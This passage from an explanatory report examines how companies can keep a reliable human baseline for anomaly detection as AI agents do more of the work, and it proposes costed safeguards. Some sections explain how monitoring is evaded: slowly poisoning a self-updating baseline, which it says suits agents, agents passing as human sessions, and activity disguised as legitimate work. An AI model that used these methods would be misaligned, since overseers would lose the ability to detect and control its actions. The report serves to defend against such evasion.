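The table compares this detector with two other results from the same study. CodeBERT, using commit messages alone, had a recall of 0.809 on a balanced sample, but its implied false positive rate was about 25%. The last column shows that the word-based detector caught only 2.4% of Claude Code commits when its training data contained none.

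| Agents' share of all commits | Left over, best detector on the full test | Left over, CodeBERT | Left over, unfamiliar agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9% | 3% | 2% | 6% |
| 50% | 35% | 20% | 50% |
| 90% | 83% | 70% | 90% |

The best detector on the full test only cuts the ratio of agent to human records roughly in half, whatever the starting ratio. Sorting looks quite useful in the first row, which roughly matches the share of marked commits today. But to keep contamination below 5% with the same false positive rate, the detector would need a recall of about 95% when agents write half of the commits and 99.5% when they write nine tenths.

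The error rates, assumed here to be fixed, could rise or fall. Retraining helps. When Horikawa and colleagues trained their main detector on data up to July 2026 instead of June 2025 alone, its recall on Claude Code commits from August 2026 rose from 7.5% to 18.5%, at about the same precision. New agents, shorter agent messages and people who write more like agents would all increase errors. A company can also lower the threshold, which catches more agents but discards more human records.

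These detectors rely mostly on long messages and large changes, so they would discard records from people who explain their work at length and leave short agent commits in the human set. That set would also cover a narrower range than real human work.

In the example, file counts for people and agents are so far apart that a cutoff at 100 files an hour would sort nearly every ordinary session correctly. This gives a clean human baseline, but the cutoff can't be used to choose which new sessions to compare with it. It would group the misused account, at 200 files, with the agents, where the account scores (200 − 400) / 100 = −2 and raises no alert.

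### A detector that keeps relearning

Many detectors update their baselines automatically, so they adapt to dishonest changes in people's work as well as honest ones. Suppose an account normally reads 20 files an hour, with a standard deviation of 10, and its baseline covers the previous 14 days. Its owner gradually hands more work to an agent, and the hourly count rises by two files each day.

The average of the previous 14 days lags the current day by 7.5 days, so each new day is only 15 files above it. The steady rise also widens the baseline's spread to about 13, so a typical score is about 1.2. Random variation might cause an alert or two. After 90 days the account reads 200 files an hour, which scores 18 on the original baseline but still about 1.2 on the current one.

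An intruder could do the same on purpose, in an attack called poisoning. The intruder introduces an activity in steps too small to cause an alert until the baseline accepts it, then uses it to do harm. Keeping flagged records out of the baseline, as the Wells Fargo method does, gives little protection because the detector never flags most of the steps. The attack may suit an agent better than a person because software can easily wait between steps.

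*From Noise to Signal* calls the general effect "baseline normalisation" and adds that attackers can spread their activity over time or imitate legitimate work. It bases this on earlier research on changing data and mimicry. Its own experiment did not measure how a baseline degrades over months.

Retraining a detector on its own labels can create another feedback loop. The agent records that it misses in one round become examples of human work in the next, so it misses more like them. The human records that it wrongly removes are absent from the next round, so similar people's records look more unusual. Marks slow this process because they supply labels that don't depend on the detector's earlier guesses, but they help less as fewer agents carry them.

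### Would good agent baselines be enough?

One could argue that a company whose agents do most of the work needs good baselines for those agents and can discard its old baseline for human activity. This argument can be tested against the four cases a detector may face.

The reply is right about a declared agent that misbehaves. The agent's own baseline flags both the drop to 60 files and the jump to 800, without any human records. But the agent baseline must be kept up to date, because agents come and go quickly. Khosravani and Mockus counted 3,543 commits from OpenHands' account in January 2025 and 607 that October, although incomplete recent data may exaggerate the fall.

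It is much weaker for an agent that passes as a person. A company could check whether an employee's session resembles any known agent, but the 2.4% recall on unfamiliar Claude Code commits suggests that this check could miss most sessions run by a new one. Checking for activity beyond human limits, such as working without sleep, still gives some protection and doesn't require a baseline. But an agent that stays within those limits can be caught only by comparing its activity with what that employee, or people like them, normally do.

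Losing the human baseline matters most when a person misuses an account. The account that fetches 200 files stands out against a human baseline but looks like a slow agent against an agent baseline. If the person asks a declared agent to fetch the files instead, that agent's baseline might catch the unusual request. Agent baselines could therefore catch more of this misuse as companies route more access through agents, provided that people can no longer reach the same files directly.

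Good agent baselines would stop many of the false alarms that coding agents now cause through unusual but harmless activity. They would not prevent false alarms about an honest employee who scores −3.2 in a stream dominated by agent records, or about a compliance analyst who reads files in bulk for good reasons. Whoever reviews those alerts can dismiss them quickly only with some record of what such people usually do.

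Current attacks also give little reason to rely on agent baselines. These baselines work best against misuse by a company's own agents, and Intezer's data contained no confirmed case of that. This could change as companies give their agents more access.

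## Ways to keep a usable human reference

A company that wants to keep comparing people with people can freeze records from before agents arrived, reserve some current work for people, or regularly update its baseline with new records that include evidence of who made them.

| Strategy | What it preserves | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen archive | Human records from before agents | Storage, and keeping old data about staff | Work changes, so normal activity starts to look unusual |
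| Reserved human work | New records of people working | Staff time and the lost help of agents | People use AI anyway, or the reserved work is unlike the rest |
| Refreshed baseline | Current records with evidence of origin | Constant labelling and checking | Unmarked agent records get in |

### Archives from before AI text spread

In March 2023 the programmer John Graham-Cumming set up a website that lists online sources free of AI-generated content, and readers can suggest additions. Graham-Cumming's *Low-background Steel* (2025), a blog post about the site, mentions a copy of Wikipedia from before ChatGPT's release, Project Gutenberg's library of older books, and GitHub's Arctic Code Vault.

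The post and the site are both named after steel made before the first nuclear test in 1945. Steelmaking uses large amounts of air or oxygen, and after 1945 the air contained traces of fallout that ended up in the metal. Builders of sensitive radiation detectors therefore looked for older steel, often from sunken ships.

The comparison with steel is helpful up to a point. Fallout has declined since the 1960s, so new steel is now clean enough for most instruments, and Electronic Design's *Why Pre-Nuclear Steel Matters for Ultra-Sensitive Radiation Detectors* reports that custom-made steel and titanium can replace the salvaged kind. The share of AI text, however, is still rising. Old steel also stays usable, while a record of how people worked in 2020 becomes a worse guide to their work every year. People never stopped producing human work, so the reference doesn't have to come only from old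 records. But it is hard to show that new work is human, because no instrument can reliably identify who wrote a paragraph in the way a laboratory can measure the radioactivity of steel.

The Arctic Code Vault shows how much an archive's original purpose matters. GitHub built it to preserve software for 1,000 years. GitHub's *If you don’t make it beautiful, it’s for sure doomed* (2022) describes 188 reels of film, stored in a former coal mine, that hold the work of nearly four million developers. The snapshot dates from 2 February 2020, before coding agents existed. It covers every public repository with at least 250 stars (users' bookmarks), and less popular ones with recent activity.

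However, according to GitHub's *FAQ*, the vault contains only the latest version of each project's main branch. It has a list of contributors but no commit messages, and the public can't access the film. A researcher could use such a snapshot to study how people's code looked in 2020, but it would be useless as a baseline for commits, because the detectors that tell agents' commits from people's rely mostly on message length. The Internet Archive and Software Heritage, two non-profit partners in the same programme, keep full project histories that anyone can read. They also keep adding new code, so a researcher has to choose a cutoff date. Even a 2020 cutoff keeps commits by older bots, such as those that update dependencies.

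A regularly updated reference can also become an archive when its updates stop. The software library wordfreq gives word frequencies in many languages, based on sources that include the open web. Its maintainer, Robyn Speer, stopped updating the data in 2024, leaving a snapshot that ends in 2021. Speer explains in *Why wordfreq will not be updated* that the main reason was that AI text had polluted the web, so counting words there no longer measured how people write. Speer's example is "delve", which ChatGPT used so much that the word's overall frequency rose about tenfold.

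Besides AI text, Speer gives two other reasons. Speer writes that X and Reddit had closed off or put high prices on data that used to be free, and that people had come to associate collecting text with training AI models, which Speer wanted no part of. Similarly, a company's records may become contaminated, a software supplier may stop providing logs, and staff may object to the collection.

The frozen word counts are still a good reference for 2021, but they don't include words coined in 2023. A detector built on these counts would treat such a word as extremely rare, whoever used it.

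### Proving that a file is old

An archive is useful only if people can trust its dates, and anyone with access to a file can usually change its date. A hash and a timestamp can fix this. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, often 256 bits long. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same string.

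Suppose a company wants to protect its sign-in log for 2023. It computes the log's hash h and sends h, but not the log itself, to a timestamping service. The service adds the current time T, signs the pair (h, T) and returns the signed pair. Years later, an auditor computes the log's hash again. If the result is h and the signature is valid, the log existed in exactly this form at time T.

The company can protect a million records with one timestamp. It hashes each record, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single hash remains, which it timestamps. To prove later that a record belonged to the set, it needs to show only the record and the hash paired with its branch at each step, which is about 20 hashes because 2²⁰ is roughly a million. The company can therefore delete most of the records, for privacy for instance, and still prove that the rest haven't changed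 since the timestamp.

*Time stamping: an urgent neglected AI safety measure*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts timestamps with ordinary signatures. If Alice signs the statement "I wrote this in 2023", Bob has to trust Alice. A timestamp removes the need to trust her, and the post argues that Bob needn't trust anyone else either. That is true if the hash appeared somewhere public that nobody can rewrite, but with a single timestamping service, he still has to trust its clock and signing key.

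A timestamp proves that a file existed by a certain time, though the file may be much older. This helps establish a human reference, because a commit with a timestamp from 2020 can't be the work of an agent released in 2025. But once capable agents are available, the timestamp on a new report can't show whether an inspector typed the report or an agent generated it.

Timestamping an old log today can't show that it was unaltered before then. If someone removed entries from the 2023 log last month, the timestamp can only show whether the altered version has changed since it was stamped. Companies that want to use old records later therefore have a reason to stamp them soon.

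### Projects that refuse AI contributions

Some open-source projects have tried to keep AI-generated code out for reasons other than preserving a human baseline, though their rules might seem to create a current supply of human code. The Linux distribution Gentoo banned such code in April 2024. A report by The Register, quoted in Tux Machines' *NetBSD’s New Policy* (2024), gives copyright, quality and ethics as the grounds. A month later the operating system NetBSD added a rule that AI-generated code is "presumed to be tainted" and that developers must not commit it without written approval from the project's core team.

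QEMU, a program that imitates computer hardware, had a stricter policy of declining any contribution that maintainers knew or suspected contained AI output, although contributors could still use AI for research and debugging. In May 2026, Bonzini (2026) proposed in *docs/devel* that QEMU allow AI for tests, documentation, mechanical changes and bug fixes of up to 20 lines. Other uses would need a maintainer's agreement. Linuxiac's *QEMU May Relax Its Ban on AI-Generated Contributions* described the change as under consideration.

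Bonzini's reasons suggest that such bans may not last. A total ban was easy to keep while AI output was rarely usable, but better tools made it harder to justify, and projects that accepted AI code had not run into serious legal trouble. The proposal still kept core code mostly off limits, partly because AI makes patches easier to write but not easier to review.

Peter Maydell, another QEMU developer, was least happy about using AI for documentation. Code at least has to compile and pass tests, while only human readers check a manual. Maydell added that documentation ideally records what developers intended, and that this is lost if a model generates it from the code. Anomaly detection suffers too, because a reviewer needs an independent account of what a program should do to tell whether it is misbehaving. Michael Tsirkin replied that AI is a great help to people who aren't native English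 speakers.

The proposal includes a new commit line, "AI-used-for:", followed by "code", "tests", "docs" or "research". The line doesn't name the model. Knowing what AI was used for would be more useful than a tool's name for building a human baseline, because a commit with human code and AI-written tests could still supply the human code. Contributors would not have to declare autocomplete, though, so some AI-written code would remain unmarked.

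A ban on AI code is hard to check from outside. NetBSD's guidelines tell developers who commit someone else's code to ask the author whether it is entirely their own work, a check that depends on an honest answer. A ban may well reduce the amount of AI code, but it also gives contributors who use AI anyway a strong reason to remove every mark of it. A project with no marked commits may therefore contain less AI code than other projects, or its AI code may be better hidden.

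### When supposedly human answers come from AI

People who only promise to do the work themselves may still use a language model. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarise research abstracts. Using keystroke records and a text classifier, they estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model.

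A follow-up by Veselovsky and colleagues, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, tested ways to discourage workers from using language models. About 30% of workers used a model when given no instructions about it. Asking them not to and making it harder, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut this by about half. If 15% of a company's "human" records came from AI, that would be three times the level that hid the misused account in the file-read example. Asking workers not to use a model also led them to leave more of the essential information out of their summaries.

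Surveys have a similar weakness. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI agent that takes surveys as an invented person. It passed 99.8% of attention checks, the questions that researchers include to catch careless or automated respondents. This result doesn't measure how many panel members use such an agent. A company might see lower rates among its employees, who have less to gain from cheating than people paid per completed survey, but it shouldn't assume that the rate is zero.

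### Supervised samples and their bias

A company can get better evidence by watching some of the work. It could invite employees to work for two hours on a computer it controls, which runs only permitted programs and blocks outside AI services, with an observer in the room. This gives a small number of records whose origin is nearly certain.

The same approach can test a larger set of reserved work. Suppose a share c of all reserved sessions secretly involves an agent, and the company inspects n sessions at random. The chance that it finds no violation is

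(1 − c)ⁿ.

If 5% of sessions break the rule, the chance that every inspection finds nothing falls below 5% after 59 inspections. A company that inspects 59 sessions and finds nothing can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than one session in 20 breaks the rule. To rule out a share of 1%, it needs about 300 clean inspections. The calculation assumes that an inspector would notice every violation and that people don't know about the inspection beforehand, since anyone who did could switch the agent off.

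Even perfectly clean samples can mislead if the reserved work is different from ordinary work. Imagine that employees open 10 files an hour when answering letters and 60 when reviewing contracts. In ordinary weeks they spend half their time on each, which gives an average of 35 files. If the company reserves a quiet afternoon on which they spend 80% of the time on letters, the average in the sample is

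0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 20.

An employee who spends an ordinary hour on contracts would then look much more unusual than they are. The company can correct for this by weighting the two tasks by how often they occur in ordinary weeks, if it records which task each session involved. Weighting cannot help with a task that never occurs in the reserved hours.

A more basic problem with banning agents from the sample is that employees would then work as they did before they had agents, while the detector needs examples of what employees themselves do now. It would be better to let them use their agents during the supervised hours, with the agents under separate accounts, and record whether the employee or the agent took each action.

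### Refreshing the baseline without losing control of it

A refreshed baseline depends on labels that people and software attach when they create a record, such as an agent's own account or a line in a commit message. Many records will still have no reliable label, and a system with only two classes usually counts those as human. With a third class, "unknown or mixed", the system can count a record as human only if there is positive evidence of a person, such as keyboard input on a managed computer with no agent running.

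In the earlier example with 60 agent sessions and 40 human ones, about 7 unmarked agent sessions made up 15% of the human set. Suppose the company also requires evidence of a person, and that half of the human sessions and one in 20 of the unmarked agent sessions have it. The human set shrinks to 20 human sessions and about 0.4 agent sessions, so contamination falls below 2%. But the company loses half of its human records, and the rest may be unrepresentative, because people who work from home or on unusual equipment are less likely to have the evidence.

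The unknown class also needs monitoring, or intruders would try to get their sessions placed in it. It seems promising to apply fixed rules to these sessions, compare each account with its own history, and track how large the class is. For example, an account whose sessions have always counted as human and suddenly all become unknown is worth investigating, even if it reads its usual number of files. Scoring the sessions against both baselines doesn't work well. If the detector uses the lower of the two anomaly scores, the account that reads 200 files passes as a slow agent, and if it uses the higher, every unmarked agent looks like a person behaving very abnormally.

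Updates are safer if the company keeps each version of the baseline with its timestamp and labelling rules. If the company discovers in June that an unmarked agent has been running since April, it can return to the March version and rebuild from there, which it couldn't do if the detector continuously overwrote its baseline.

Keeping versions also makes it possible to compare new activity with both a fixed baseline and a recent one:

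| Compared with the fixed baseline | Compared with the recent baseline | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Ordinary work |
| Unusual | Unusual | A sudden change to something new |
| Unusual | Normal | A gradual change, honest or deliberate |
| Normal | Unusual | A return to old habits, perhaps because an agent has stopped |

A fixed baseline helps against slow poisoning. The account that adds two files a day barely stands out against a 14-day baseline, but it passes the fixed baseline's threshold of 50 files after 15 days.

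The fixed baseline would also flag honest employees whose work has changed, so the company has to compare each employee's change with their colleagues'. If a department's median has risen from 20 to 55 files and one account has risen from 20 to 200, the department-wide increase explains 35 of that account's 180 extra files, leaving 145 unexplained. This correction fails if agents are secretly running on most of the department's accounts, because the median then reflects the agents' activity.

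### An illustrative procedure for a company of 500 people

The following procedure is an illustration. No company is known to have tested it, and its numbers are assumptions.

1. The company collects its sign-in and file logs from before its first agent, reduces them to daily counts for each role, and has the result timestamped. This is its first fixed baseline.
2. It gives every agent its own account and logs on whose behalf the agent acts. Employees get an easy way to register agents they have set up themselves, without punishment for having done so.
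3. It sorts new sessions into human, agent, and unknown or mixed. A missing agent label never makes a session human.
4. Each month it picks 25 employees and times at random for a supervised session of two hours. They do their normal work, with their agents if they use them, and an observer notes who does what. The company compares these notes with the labels in the log.
5. Each month it builds new human and agent baselines from the median and the median absolute deviation, and saves them as a new version. It puts them into use only if the human baseline roughly agrees with the supervised sessions.
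6. It scores sessions daily against the recent baselines and weekly against the fixed one. All the scores share one budget of ten false alarms a day. If a department's work has clearly changed, a named person approves a new fixed baseline, and the old one stays on file.
7. Every three months, testers carry out 40 harmless imitations of misuse, some by people and some by agents. The company scores the same records with separate and with pooled baselines.

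The last step shows whether the rest is worth continuing. Both methods will probably catch or both will miss most of the 40 cases, so only the cases on which they disagree help compare them. If they disagree on ten and the separate baselines catch nine or more, luck is an unlikely explanation, because this would happen only about 1% of the time if the methods were equally good. If the separate baselines catch only six, the company has learned very little and should test again before spending more.

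The supervised sessions total 300 a year. If the labels are right in all of them, the company can be fairly confident that honest labelling faults affect fewer than 1% of such sessions. It learns much less about employees who hide an agent, because they are unlikely to run it in front of an observer.

### Weighing the cost against the gain

The supervised sessions take 600 hours a year. If maintaining the baselines takes another 200, the total is 800 hours, or about half a full-time job. At €50 an hour, that is €40,000 a year.

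Suppose the company suffers one serious misuse of an employee's account every five years, and separate baselines raise the chance of catching it from 50% to 70%. The company would then catch 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 additional cases a year, or one every 25 years. To justify €40,000 a year, each additional case caught would have to save €1 million. That is plausible for a bank or a hospital, but probably not for most companies of this size. A company could instead use the improvement to reduce alerts. Handling four fewer a day, at 15 minutes each, would save 250 hours over 250 working days, but that time is worth less than a third of the annual cost.

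Reserving whole periods for people to work without agents would lose far more working time. In a company of 500, one afternoon a week covers 2,000 working hours. If agents make people 10% more productive, the company loses the equivalent of 200 hours every week, compared with about 12 for the supervised sessions.

The best evidence that a person did the work, such as keystroke timing or screen recordings, is also the most intrusive, and a company that collects it could easily end up using it to judge performance. Employees who expect that may move their agents to private devices, which would make the labels less accurate. The company can reduce these risks by recording only whether there was keyboard input, keeping the observers' notes from managers, and deleting detailed logs after a few months.

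Keeping years of staff logs can also be hard to justify under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. GitHub's FAQ addresses personal data in its archives by noting that the GDPR gives archives a special legal status, but an ordinary employer can't count on that status. Daily counts for each role are easier to defend, but they can't show how a particular employee used to work, and if only one person holds a role, the counts are still a record of that person.

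Separate agent accounts are worth having even if detection doesn't improve, because they let a company trace an agent's actions and cut off its access. Timestamped snapshots cost little. The supervised sessions are expensive, so a smaller company might run them for only three months to find out how wrong its labels are.
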